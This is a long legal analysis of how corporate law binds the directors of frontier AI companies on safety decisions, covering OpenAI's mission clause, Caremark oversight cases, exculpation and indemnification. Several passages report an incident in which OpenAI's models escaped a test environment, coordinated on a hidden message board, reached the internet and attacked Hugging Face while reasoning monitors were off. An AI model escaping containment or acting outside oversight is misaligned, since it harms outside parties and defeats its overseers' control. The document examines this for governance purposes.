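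The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires OpenAI's charter to make directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues, where they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Delaware's attorney general obtained the same commitment, and OpenAI put the clause in Article III. The normal balancing duty applies to all other questions.

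The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI roughly as capable as people across most tasks, benefits all of humanity. In the worked example, OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the shareholders' $30 billion. They would not necessarily have to delay the release, since they could argue that people need the model's benefits soon or that its revenue would pay for safer models later. A judge might be suspicious of the revenue argument, but the clause does not clearly rule it out, because the argument treats money as a means to the mission.

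The exact wording of the mission matters more when directors may consider only the mission. Fortune (2026) reported that the nonprofit had removed all references to safety from the mission statement in its 2025 tax form. That should not affect the directors' duty, because the agreement with California fixes the mission as stated in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation.

#### Who could enforce it

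Shareholders could try to enforce the clause, but most would be suing against their own financial interest. Microsoft owns about 27% of the company, and employees and other investors own most of the shares that the Foundation does not. It is also unclear whether shareholders would need to hold 2% of the shares to sue. Section 367 sets that threshold for suits to enforce the balancing duty, but this clause replaces balancing with a single goal, so the owner of one share might argue that the threshold does not apply.

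The Foundation has better reasons to sue and a simpler remedy, since it can replace the company's directors. But as of September 2026, every member of the Foundation's board except Zico Kolter also sat on the company's board, so they would have been judging their own decisions. The Foundation also has a right to extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this will make the Foundation favor speed.

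The attorneys general are the most independent of the possible enforcers. Delaware News describes Delaware's attorney general as representing the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity". But an attorney general would have to challenge a particular release indirectly, probably by showing that the nonprofit's directors had failed in their own duties, for example by keeping company directors who had ignored the mission.

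California can also sue over the agreement in San Francisco Superior Court. But the agreement provides only that the charter contains the clause, and OpenAI could reply that the charter does contain it. If the company wanted to change its mission, the nonprofit would have to consent and give California 21 days' notice first. That would give the attorney general time to object, but the agreement includes no power to veto the change.

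Any of these plaintiffs would also need evidence of what the directors had considered. A board that released a model to meet a revenue target could still cite the interests of humanity throughout its minutes, and the only evidence of its actual motive might be a careless email or a former colleague's testimony.

The clause may be more useful as a defense. If shareholders sued because OpenAI delayed a model on safety grounds, the directors could answer that the charter forbade them to consider the lost profit. That is a stronger defense than the statute alone would give them, and much stronger than any that Meta's or Alphabet's directors have.

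#### What counts as a safety issue

The agreement does not define "safety and security issues", but it includes among them the decisions of the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee and the company board's decisions "with respect to such matters". The phrase covers a vote on whether to release a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. It less clearly covers decisions about how many people to assign to testing, whether to accept a military contract, or when to announce a launch date that leaves testers only two weeks. Lobbying against a safety law might fall outside it. OpenAI has not publicly explained how it reads the phrase.

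If the clause covered only the final vote on a release, directors could weigh profit in all the earlier decisions that determine how much they know when they vote. If it covered everything that affects safety, it would govern much of what a frontier AI company does, including its budget. The attorneys general probably intended something in between, and a court would have to decide what the clause covers.

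Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the clause in September 2026, after OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On June 27, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that there was no need to stop them. After the models crashed an internal server on July 4, the company fixed it and resumed testing three days later.

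These were plainly safety decisions, and they turned out badly. But the rating is based on the failures themselves, and there is no public evidence that any director put profit first. It is not known whether the Safety and Security Committee had heard about the earlier problems. The clause restricts what directors may consider when they make a decision, so it does little about dangers they never hear about.

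## The duty of oversight: when ignoring danger becomes bad faith

The duty of oversight requires directors to make an effort to learn about dangers inside the company. They must set up a system for reporting the company's most serious risks to the board, and they must not ignore the system's warnings in bad faith. The duty matters most when management tests or releases a model without a board vote.

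### Two routes to liability

In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court gave shareholders two ways to win an oversight claim. They can show that the directors made no attempt to set up a reporting system, or that the directors had one but consciously failed to monitor it, usually by ignoring warnings, which lawyers call "red flags".

Directors are liable for a failure of oversight only if they acted in bad faith. They must have known that they were not doing their jobs, or have ignored red flags in front of them, as Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera* (2019) puts it. Directors who honestly run a poor system, or whose system missed the danger, are not liable. Without this requirement, almost any corporate disaster could lead to a claim, because someone can usually find an old report that mentioned the risk.

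Most rulings come early, when the defendants ask the judge to dismiss the suit. The judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would amount to bad faith. Suits that survive this stage usually settle, so even in the best-known rulings against directors, the judge did not find that any director had acted in bad faith.

### From Caremark to McDonald's

Caremark International was a health-care company whose employees paid doctors for referring patients, which federal law prohibited. It pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements. Shareholders sued the directors, and in 1996 the parties asked Chancellor William Allen to approve a settlement that would cost the directors nothing. Allen approved it because the claims were weak. The company had an ethics guide and internal audits, and there was no evidence that the directors had known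 of the crimes. Under an earlier case, directors could trust their employees until something looked suspicious. But Allen wrote that directors must also try in good faith to make sure a reporting system exists. He called the claim that directors had failed to do this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

*Stone* concerned AmSouth, a bank that paid $50 million in fines and penalties after its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. The bank had a compliance officer, trained its staff and sent the board regular reports. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the shareholders' lawsuit because the directors had not acted in bad faith, even though the system had failed. Patrick Meson, an in-house lawyer at a New York investment bank, explains that the court also placed oversight under the duty of loyalty, so exculpation clauses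 do not protect directors who breach it.

For more than two decades after *Caremark*, very few of these suits survived. Then, in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit over a listeria outbreak at the ice cream company Blue Bell go ahead under the first route. Bacteria in the company's plants had caused the outbreak, which killed three people and forced Blue Bell to recall all its products and stop production, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019). Blue Bell had food-safety manuals, and government inspectors visited its plants. But the board had no food-safety committee and no schedule for safety reports, and its minutes did not mention the repeated positive tests for listeria, as Midpage's *Marchand v. Barnhill* recounts. The plaintiff did not need to show that any director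 had seen a test result.

Food safety was "mission critical" for Blue Bell because the company made only ice cream. A company that makes only frontier models would find it hard to argue that model safety is less important to its business.

*Boeing* (2021) followed two crashes of the 737 MAX that killed 346 people. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and directors received no regular safety reports. According to the complaint, they treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let the suit proceed under both routes, and insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement.

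In 2023, Vice Chancellor Laster extended the duty to officers in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's. Shareholders alleged that David Fairhurst, the global head of human resources, had ignored signs of widespread harassment and harassed employees himself. Laster held that officers must watch for red flags in their own area and report serious ones upward. He later dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded with new policies and training.

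The rule for officers is important at a frontier AI company, where executives and safety staff see test results long before directors do.

### Boeing's second case

In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of a Boeing plane at about 15,000 feet because workers had removed its bolts for a repair and not put them back. Shareholders sued again. Zurn, by then a Delaware Supreme Court justice sitting in the lower court, dismissed the case on August 13, 2026, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*.

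Since the crashes, the board had gained an Aerospace Safety Committee and begun to receive extensive reports on manufacturing risks, which the shareholders used as their main evidence. Their complaint devoted 95 pages to routine papers that mentioned inexperienced workers, supplier problems and weak quality control. Zurn replied that directors are not liable "merely because a generalized risk materialized", as Mondaq's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference To Directors In Risk Management Cases* reports. A red flag has to make the need to act so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty.

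By this standard, a memo reporting that a particular model broke out of its test environment last week, and that the test is still running, is probably a red flag, but a quarterly slide reporting that models are getting better at hacking probably is not.

### Breaking the law and taking a business risk

Directors may let a company take large risks but not break the law. In *Citigroup* (2009), shareholders sued after the bank lost billions on securities tied to risky home loans. The red flags they cited were mostly public, such as falling house prices and failing lenders. Chancellor Chandler dismissed the oversight claim. He reasoned that these signs showed that the market was getting worse, and that a court could not decide whether the bank had taken too much risk without judging in hindsight.

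*Massey* (2011) followed an explosion in a West Virginia coal mine that killed 29 people. Massey Energy had a long record of safety violations, and shareholders alleged its board had let management put profit ahead of compliance. Vice Chancellor Leo Strine thought this claim would probably survive a motion to dismiss, though he refused to block the company's sale. "Delaware law does not charter law breakers," he wrote. Directors may approve legal business risks, such as a bank's risky loans, but they may not choose to pay fines instead of properly ventilating a mine, even if that would cost less.

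The SolarWinds case shows how sharply courts distinguish business risk from lawbreaking. Hackers hid malicious code in the company's software and sent it to thousands of customers. The full board had received no report on cybersecurity for about two years, and the Court of Chancery accepted that cybersecurity was mission critical for such a business. It still dismissed the suit in 2022, largely because the directors had not let the company break any law. Liability for ignoring a purely business risk would require "an extreme hypothetical", in words quoted in the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*.

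The Safra Center thinks that AI could supply that hypothetical because some of its possible harms are so large. This is plausible, but a judge would still look for bad faith, which the scale of a disaster does not prove. A board might be liable if it received a credible forecast of mass deaths and never discussed it, but probably not if it discussed the forecast for an hour and went ahead lawfully, since that would be a business judgment.

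### New AI laws and old promises

A developer's safety measures used to be almost entirely a matter of company policy, so *Citigroup* would have made it hard for shareholders to bring oversight claims over them. New laws now require some of these measures. The table covers the main rules for the largest developers as of December 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
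| In force? | Yes, since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Yes, since August 2025; the European Commission gained the power to fine in August 2026 |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new frontier model; assess risks from internal use | Similar to California's | Test the most capable models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, and keep them secure |
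| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Only California's attorney general can seek the penalties that O'Melveny describes. Companies must also send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that Illinois has passed a similar law that also requires outside safety auditors.

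These American laws do not set a maximum level of danger. An earlier version of New York's bill would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped the ban. The EU goes further, since the Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal.

The rule in California's SB 53 that matters most to directors is probably the requirement that a company follow its own framework. Suppose the framework promises an outside safety test before every release, but the tester needs three more weeks and the delay would cost $400 million. Before SB 53, a board that broke this promise would mostly have been making a business decision. Now it would also risk a penalty of up to $1 million, though that is far less than the delay would cost.

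But a board that knowingly accepted the fine as a cost of doing business would be acting as Massey's directors allegedly did. If the model then caused a disaster, a shareholder could sue to make the directors repay the company's losses from the violation, which might run to billions of dollars. SB 53 gives shareholders no right to sue, but an oversight suit would let them rely on the law indirectly.

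Because SB 53 makes safety promises more binding, it gives companies a reason to reduce this risk by promising less. A company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California and EU rules. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls it a "watered-down version" of the company's Preparedness Framework. The new document mostly covers models used outside the company, and it omits the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches critical capability. If OpenAI broke that commitment, a shareholder would have trouble showing that the company had also broken SB 53.

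### What OpenAI's board knew about the Hugging Face attack

The table shows who knew what before and after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It combines dates from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Not For Private Gain.

| Date | Event | Who is known to have known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | Models in training communicate with each other and reach the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team |
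| June 27 | Staff link suspicious activity to a test but advise that there is no need to stop it | OpenAI's responders |
| July 4–7 | An internal server crashes; OpenAI repairs it and resumes testing | Leaders of the security response, who did not know about the models' message board |
| July 11–12 | The models break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI, as far as is known |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public |
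| July 19–20 | An alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own models were responsible | OpenAI's security staff |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces its role and says that the Safety and Security Committee is overseeing its review | The committee |

No director appears in the public record before July 21. A shareholder who sued over the attack would need to fill that gap.

The first route looks difficult because OpenAI had a safety committee, an internal advisory group and a written process for handling risks, far more than Blue Bell had. A shareholder might argue that the committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, so the company's own board had no system. But the two boards have almost the same members, and the committee's chair may observe the company board's meetings. A judge would probably see these arrangements as a reporting system, even if an imperfect one.

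Under the second route, the shareholder would have to show that the June warning or something similar reached the directors and that they chose to ignore it. OpenAI has admitted to "weaknesses" in how it escalated early warnings, which may help the directors because it suggests that staff never passed the warnings on. As in *Stone*, the failure of a system is not evidence of bad faith. Officers who received the warnings are more exposed to liability, but public accounts do not identify them.

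Another question is what law the company broke. SB 53 requires companies to report four kinds of "critical safety incidents", three of which involve actual harm such as death or injury. The fourth covers models that deceive their developer in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Arnold and Llerena find it unclear whether the attack qualified, because it caused no physical injury and little financial harm. A California official testified in August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

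Two investigations could still produce evidence of what OpenAI's leaders knew. California's attorney general is examining the attack. A US Senate subcommittee has demanded OpenAI's records, and its chair, Josh Hawley, called the company "reckless" for continuing to test, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. The outside researchers whom OpenAI let in did not settle what its leaders knew, because they had agreed not to assess how well the company responded.

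Finally, the shareholder would have to identify a loss to OpenAI. The company has said that its new security work brought significant costs and delays to its research, so the loss might be the easiest part to prove.

On the public evidence, a Delaware court would probably dismiss the suit. A second incident of the same kind would be much more dangerous for the directors. OpenAI has publicly called the July attack a "warning shot" and has since regularly briefed the committee on new security controls. Directors could no longer say that nobody had told them, and they would have to show that they had responded, as Boeing's board did after the crashes. Their best evidence so far is that OpenAI paused part of its training and that its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

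### The suit against Alphabet's board

In November 2026, a shareholder sued Alphabet's directors in a California federal court for ignoring red flags about AI, though the suit is not about dangerous models. Eslinger (2026), in *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*, reports that the suit accuses the company of unlawfully training on creative works, images and voiceprints and of misleading the public, which led to a "tidal wave of litigation".

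Shareholders had already filed at least five similar suits against leaders of Nvidia, Microsoft, Adobe and Apple, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Before retiring, Tim Cook sued in copyright shareholder derivative lawsuit* (2026). The *Apple Derivative Complaint* (2026) alleges that directors and officers knew the company was violating copyright and an Illinois law on biometric data. The focus on copyright and voiceprints makes legal sense because a plaintiff who can point to a statute avoids the *Citigroup* problem, while one who says only that a model was too dangerous may still face it. But directors who honestly believed, on competent legal advice, that the training was lawful did not knowingly break the law, even if a court later disagrees.

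Alphabet has already faced an oversight suit over antitrust violations. In a settlement that a judge approved in September 2025, it committed $500 million to compliance and created a board-level Risk and Compliance Committee. The lawyers said in *Response to June 18 Court Order ECF No. 90 Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025) that the committee would help directors "engage with any future red flags". The committee makes it harder to claim that Alphabet has no reporting system, and its papers may also show what directors heard about AI.

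Delaware law governs this suit too. But according to Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), no Delaware court had ruled on an oversight claim about AI by May 14, 2026. Law360's *Operational AI Washing* also found no final decision, and no such ruling has become widely known since.

### Does a written warning protect directors or expose them?

Shareholders of Delaware companies who have a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing, can inspect certain company records before they sue. Since 2025, this right has mostly covered formal documents, including board minutes and the papers directors received. A warning in a board report is therefore much more likely to reach a plaintiff than the same warning in an engineer's email.

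This gives managers a reason to keep bad news out of board papers. They might report a failed safety test only orally, or call it "an area for further work". Directors who want to be able to say they never knew may not object.

The cases suggest that avoiding written safety records would be a mistake. The main evidence against Blue Bell's board was the lack of safety discussion in its minutes. Boeing's directors could not get the first suit dismissed when they had few safety reports, but they defeated the second when they had many. The plaintiffs in the second case could quote many written warnings, but the same documents showed that the board was paying attention.

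A written warning hurts directors most when it is specific, concerns a legal duty and gets no response. Suppose directors receive a report that monitoring is off, although the company's framework requires it for all internal tests. The report helps them if they ask for a date by which monitoring will be on and check on that date, but it may be a shareholder's best evidence against them if they just move to the next agenda item.

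Warnings can also concern the reporting system itself. In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the law professor Pierluigi Matera argues that when a company uses AI to detect risks, a drop in alerts can be as worrying as a rise, because the system may have stopped working. The same reasoning applies to AI developers. OpenAI's monitors of its models' reasoning did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, so a director who had known this beforehand would have had little reason to be reassured by a lack of alerts.

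Directors can respond to a warning without ordering a halt, for instance by ordering another test, adding a safeguard, or deciding that the risk is acceptable and recording why. The duty therefore encourages boards to learn more about their models, and it leads to delay mainly when a warning takes time to investigate or when going ahead would be illegal.

The duty of oversight still slightly favors caution. A board that ignores reports of illegal testing risks an oversight claim, but after *Citigroup* such a claim would almost certainly fail against a board that ignored reports of a rival's faster progress, because that is at worst a misjudgment of business risk.

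## Exculpation and indemnification: when directors pay themselves

Directors who breach a duty seldom pay for it themselves. An exculpation clause in the company's charter can stop a court from awarding damages against them, and indemnification lets the company cover many of the costs that remain. If a director acted in bad faith, neither protects them from a judgment in a derivative suit.

### What the charter clause removes

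Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter I. Formation* lets a company's charter exempt directors from paying damages to the company or its shareholders for a breach of duty. Delaware's legislature passed the provision in response to changes in the market for directors' insurance, according to the bill's synopsis in The Lipton Archive's *Directors and Officers Liabilities and Indemnification* (1986). These clauses are optional, but *Cooking Caremark?* calls them "ubiquitous".

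The exculpation clause cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith, intentional misconduct, knowing violations of law, improper personal benefits, or unlawful dividends and share buybacks. It mainly protects directors from damages for breaching the duty of care. Trans Union's directors, who were honest but grossly negligent, would probably owe no damages today.

Suppose a board approves a launch after the chief executive summarizes a safety report aloud and nobody asks to see it. The model causes a disaster that costs the company $2 billion, and a court finds the directors grossly negligent. Under the exculpation clause, they owe no damages. The same would be true of directors who delayed a model without asking what the delay would cost.

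Directors can also use the clause to get out of lawsuits early. In a 2015 case about the drug company Cornerstone Therapeutics, the Delaware Supreme Court held that a shareholder seeking damages must state a claim not covered by the clause against each director. If three directors of an AI company had a personal stake in a launch and six did not, the six could ask the judge to dismiss the claims against them while the case against the other three continued.

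But the exculpation clause protects directors only from paying damages, and only on claims by the company and its shareholders. A judge could still order a board to reconsider a decision. The clause does not limit claims by a government or by people a model has injured.

A new exculpation clause does not cover earlier decisions. Repealing a clause does not normally remove protection for decisions made while it was in force, so shareholders usually cannot take that protection away after a disaster.

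### Executives have less protection

Since August 2022, Delaware law has also let charters protect senior officers, except in suits by the company or by a shareholder on its behalf. Existing companies had to amend their charters to add this protection, as National Law Review's *Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Section 102(b)(7)* (2023) explains. Anthropic, founded in 2021, would have needed such an amendment.

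The extension of exculpation to officers gives little protection to an executive who releases a dangerous model. If the launch costs the company $2 billion, the loss is the company's, so the suit is derivative and the officer is not exculpated. The extension is more useful in direct suits, for example when shareholders claim that executives carelessly left information out of a merger document.

Executives make most of the release decisions at frontier AI companies, but they have less protection than the directors who supervise them. A chief executive who is also a director could owe damages for gross negligence in approving a launch as an officer, but not for an equally careless vote as a director.

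An executive worried about this liability might bring a difficult launch to the board. That would help only if the executive briefed the directors properly, since a careless briefing could itself be a breach. An executive who carelessly shelves a model is also exposed, so the liability encourages care more than delay.

The board controls the company's claims and rarely wants to sue the chief executive. A shareholder who wants to bring the claim must first overcome the board's control over it. The risk is more serious if new owners replace the board, or if the company goes bankrupt and a trustee looks for money to pay its creditors.

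The only officers a company can exculpate are those who have agreed to answer suits in Delaware, or whom the law treats as having agreed. They include the chief executive, the chief financial officer and the chief legal officer. A head of safety testing may not qualify, and so could lack exculpation even in a direct suit.

### When the company pays

Section 145 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers* sets the rules for indemnification. A company *must* pay the legal costs of a director who wins a case "on the merits or otherwise". This includes winning on a technicality, such as when a shareholder sues too late.

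A company *may* pay much more, including legal costs, settlements, judgments and fines, when the plaintiff is an outsider or a shareholder with a direct claim. The director must have acted in good faith and reasonably believed that the conduct was in the company's best interests, or at least not opposed to them. In a criminal case, the director must also have had no reasonable cause to think the conduct was unlawful. A director who was merely careless can often meet this test, and neither losing the case nor being convicted shows by itself that a director failed it.

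Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 145* explains that a company may not pay a judgment or settlement for its directors in a derivative suit. It may pay only their legal costs. Otherwise, ten directors could pay the company $100 million and the company could reimburse them, so it would recover nothing and still have lawyers to pay. Once a court has held a director liable to the company, the company needs the court's approval to pay even the director's legal costs.

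Someone has to decide whether a director acted in good faith. For a current director, the decision-maker can be the directors who are not parties to the suit, a committee of those directors, independent lawyers or the shareholders. After an AI disaster, a shareholder would probably sue the whole board, so independent lawyers might well have to decide.

#### Paying the lawyers in advance

A complicated suit can cost millions of dollars before anyone knows who will win. Section 145(e) lets the company pay a director's lawyers during the case. The director must promise to repay the money if it turns out that the company could not indemnify them, but the statute does not require any security.

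Many companies' bylaws or contracts require these payments. Even a director accused of knowingly approving an illegal release can then have the company pay for the defense. If the company refuses, the Court of Chancery can decide the dispute in a quick proceeding.

Contracts can add to a director's rights under section 145, but a federal appeals court held in 1996 that they cannot cover someone who acted in bad faith. A company normally cannot repeal a director's right under its charter or bylaws after the conduct at issue has occurred.

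#### Public benefit corporations

Directors of OpenAI and Anthropic have some extra protection if they halt a model. Under section 365(c) of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a failure to balance interests is normally not bad faith or disloyalty, and this rule also applies to indemnification under section 145. If these directors gave shareholders' returns too little weight, the company could very likely still pay their legal costs.

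Directors of Alphabet and Meta do not have this provision. If they admitted that a halt would never benefit the company, they might have trouble showing they had acted in its best interests.

### Who pays in four cases

The table assumes an ordinary derivative suit against directors of a Delaware company that has an exculpation clause. It leaves out insurance.

| What the board did | Can a court award damages? | May the company pay a judgment or settlement? | Who pays the legal costs? |
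| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Released a model carelessly | No | No, though the court should dismiss the claim | The company |
| Released a model in knowing breach of law | Yes | No | Usually the company at first; directors may have to repay it |
| Ignored warnings in bad faith | Yes | No | Usually the company at first; directors may have to repay it |
| Halted a model carelessly | No | No, though the court should dismiss the claim | The company |

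For executives sued over what they did as officers, both "No" answers in the second column would become "Yes". In a direct suit by investors, the company could pay a settlement for any director who acted in good faith.

The law treats a careless release and a careless halt the same way. Directors risk their own money in the cases in the two middle rows, which mostly concern releases and testing because few laws forbid a company to wait. This risk gives directors some reason to be cautious, but only when they have received a serious warning or know that a release would be illegal.

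Ten directors who acted in bad faith would each owe $50 million of a $500 million judgment if they split it equally, while directors who were only careless would owe nothing for the same disaster. Side A cover, the part of directors' insurance that pays when the company cannot or is not allowed to, exists largely because of this difference.

These rules therefore give directors little reason to correct slight carelessness, but a much stronger reason to avoid anything that looks like bad faith. Carelessness and bad faith overlap somewhat, since a judge deciding whether to dismiss a suit may infer from very poor supervision that the directors knew they were not doing their jobs.

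### How often outside directors have paid

Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006), in *Outside Director Liability*, tried to find every case from 1980 to 2005 in which an outside director of a public company (one who does not also manage it) had personally paid damages or legal costs. Public records rarely show who paid a settlement, so they combined searches of court decisions, news reports and regulators' announcements with a telephone survey. They interviewed senior lawyers at 24 firms that represent plaintiffs and 67 that mainly represent defendants or insurers. They also spoke to insurance companies, brokers, pension funds and current and former officials.

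The study found 13 cases. Ten involved failures of oversight, broadly defined, including the Trans Union sale. Two involved disloyalty, and one concerned directors who had improperly lowered the price of their own stock options. By comparison, investors filed 3,239 federal securities suits against public companies between 1991 and 2004 alone.

Trans Union was the only case in which directors paid after a trial, and they might not have needed to. The shareholders' suit was direct, so the company could have indemnified directors who had acted in good faith. Black and colleagues suggest that the buyer may have disputed this, and that the directors' gifts to charity were a compromise.

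The largest payments for failures of oversight followed two accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Twelve outside directors of the telecommunications company WorldCom paid a total of $24.75 million. Ten directors of the energy company Enron paid $13 million to settle investors' claims, and another $1.5 million went to settle a government case over employees' retirement savings. Both companies were bankrupt, so they could not simply pay on their directors' behalf.

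Every oversight case except Trans Union's involved bankruptcy. Black and colleagues call the most dangerous combination a "perfect storm": the company is insolvent, the likely damages exceed its insurance, the plaintiffs have a strong securities claim, and the directors at fault are wealthy. They also describe a "can't afford to win" scenario, in which even an innocent director of an insolvent company without enough insurance may settle because a trial would cost more.

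Shareholders of Fuqua Industries, a solvent company, brought a derivative suit over a deal with a related company. Fuqua paid its directors' legal costs but could not pay their damages, and the insurer had gone bankrupt. Some outside directors then contributed to the settlement themselves, even though they had not profited from the deal.

#### What the count leaves out

The researchers accept that they may have missed a few payments, because some were confidential and interviewees may have forgotten older ones. But their survey was wide enough that the true number was probably still small. The count excludes insider trading, private companies and payments that a large shareholder made on a director's behalf.

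It also leaves out executives, so the 13 cases show little about the risk to Sam Altman or Dario Amodei, who each run a company and sit on its board.

No later count of the same scope is widely known. Directors have made more payments since 2005, at least in cases over their own compensation. In 2023, for example, Tesla's directors agreed to return cash and stock options worth about $735 million to settle a derivative suit over their pay. The legal rules behind the low count are mostly unchanged, though exculpation of officers has made them slightly more protective.

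The past may be a poor guide to an AI disaster, however. A frontier AI company could cause far more harm than it could pay for, and its indemnification would be worth little once it was insolvent. Outside directors have most often paid personally when their company was insolvent. Exculpation would still help them, because a trustee who brings the company's claims is bound by the charter's limits on those claims.

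### Delaware's 2025 amendments

In 2025 Delaware passed SB 21, which made it harder to sue over deals in which insiders have a personal interest. Suppose an AI company licenses an unreleased model to a startup that the company's chief executive partly owns. If the disinterested directors know the important facts and approve the deal in good faith and without gross negligence, shareholders generally cannot use the executive's stake as grounds for damages or a court order.

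SB 21 has already influenced one case about a public benefit corporation. Greco and Guarnera report that the judge in the MPower case dismissed the suit on other grounds but would "almost certainly" have dismissed it under SB 21 too.

SB 21 changes little for most release decisions, because a normal model launch is not a deal with an insider. It matters more for people who control a board from outside, because it protects a controlling stockholder from damages for mere carelessness and defines the term to include anyone with the right to choose a majority of the directors. The OpenAI Foundation fits this definition, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust probably does too. If either body carelessly pressed a board to halt a model, shareholders could not win damages from it as a controlling stockholder without proving something worse, such as disloyalty or bad faith.

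A director does not count as biased merely because an interested person nominated or elected them. This rule helps directors chosen by the trust or the Foundation, and directors backed by a founder such as Mark Zuckerberg.

### Texas and Nevada

Texas goes considerably further. Section 21.419 of the state's business code, which the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 29* (2025) added, bars claims by a listed company or its shareholders against a director or officer for breach of duty unless the breach involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. The plaintiff must also overcome a presumption that the director was informed and acted in good faith.

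The protection applies automatically to listed companies such as SpaceX, and three differences from Delaware law matter for decisions about its Grok models. First, officers have the same protection as directors, even in derivative suits. Second, Texas law removes the claim itself, not only the damages, so a shareholder probably could not get a court order against a director either. Third, a director's personal interest does not by itself remove the protection. If directors stood to gain large bonuses from a launch, a Delaware court could make them prove that the launch was fair to the company, but under Texas law a shareholder would have to prove fraud or something similarly serious.

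The Texas presumption covers "taking or declining to take any action", so it protects a vote to halt Grok as well as a vote to release it. It may also protect directors who never considered the matter. Delaware's business judgment rule would not protect those directors from an oversight claim. It is unclear whether Texas courts will treat deliberately ignoring a warning as intentional misconduct. If they do not, directors of Texas companies will have less reason than directors of Delaware companies to act on a safety report.

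Shareholders will also find evidence harder to get. They must describe the alleged fraud or misconduct in detail at the start of a suit, but a listed Texas company can refuse a request for records if it reasonably decides that the request is connected with a derivative suit the shareholder has brought or expects to bring. Shareholders also mostly can't get emails and text messages before a suit.

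SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the document for its share offering, describes a charter that exculpates officers as well as directors and does not list derivative suits among the exceptions. It also describes planned contracts that could, with shareholders' approval, indemnify the company's leaders in some situations where Texas law would not otherwise allow it. The contracts might allow payments that Delaware would forbid.

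SpaceX requires shareholders to own 3% of its shares to bring a derivative suit, the highest threshold Texas allows. Fortune (2026) concluded that probably only Elon Musk would own enough to sue, which is slightly too strong because the Texas law counts shareholders who have agreed to act together as one. A few large investment funds could reach 3% together, but they would have to be willing to sue a company whose shares they hold.

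Nevada has a similar rule that protects directors and officers unless the company's charter opts out. To win damages, a plaintiff must prove a breach involving intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. Nevada also lets a company pay a director's settlement of a derivative suit, which Delaware forbids. Musk founded xAI as a Nevada company, but it merged with SpaceX in February 2026, so Texas law would now govern a suit against the parent company's directors.

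Delaware, Texas and Nevada all protect careless directors from paying damages. Texas and Nevada mainly reduce the remaining risk of liability for disloyalty and poor oversight. Oversight claims are one of the few parts of Delaware law that favor caution, so reincorporating in either state probably weakens that effect.

### Britain and China

British law makes it much harder to protect careless directors. Directors must use reasonable care, so a plaintiff need not show gross negligence. The Companies Act 2006 voids any clause that would exempt a director in advance from liability to the company for negligence or breach of duty. In the unread safety report example, British directors could owe the company the full $2 billion.

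A company may also buy insurance for its directors and indemnify them against many claims by outsiders, though not against criminal fines or regulators' penalties. Shareholders can forgive a breach afterward, but the votes of the director concerned and people connected with that director do not count. A court can excuse a director who acted honestly and reasonably.

British shareholders need a judge's permission to continue a derivative claim, and such claims are rare. *Liability Risk for Outside Directors*, a companion to Black and colleagues' study, found that outside directors of public companies rarely paid personally in other countries either, despite large differences in the law. Directors may therefore fear the stricter British rule more than their likely losses under it justify.

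It is also unlikely to govern the main decisions about a leading model currently. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent, Alphabet, is a Delaware company. Alphabet is unlikely to sue the directors of its own British subsidiary over a launch it wanted.

China's revised Company Law, in force since July 2024, creates a risk for directors that Delaware exculpation does not cover. Under Article 191, if a director or senior manager harms someone while doing their job, the company must compensate that person, and the director or manager is also liable if they acted intentionally or with gross negligence. A person injured by a model could therefore try to sue directors who approved its release without looking at the test results.

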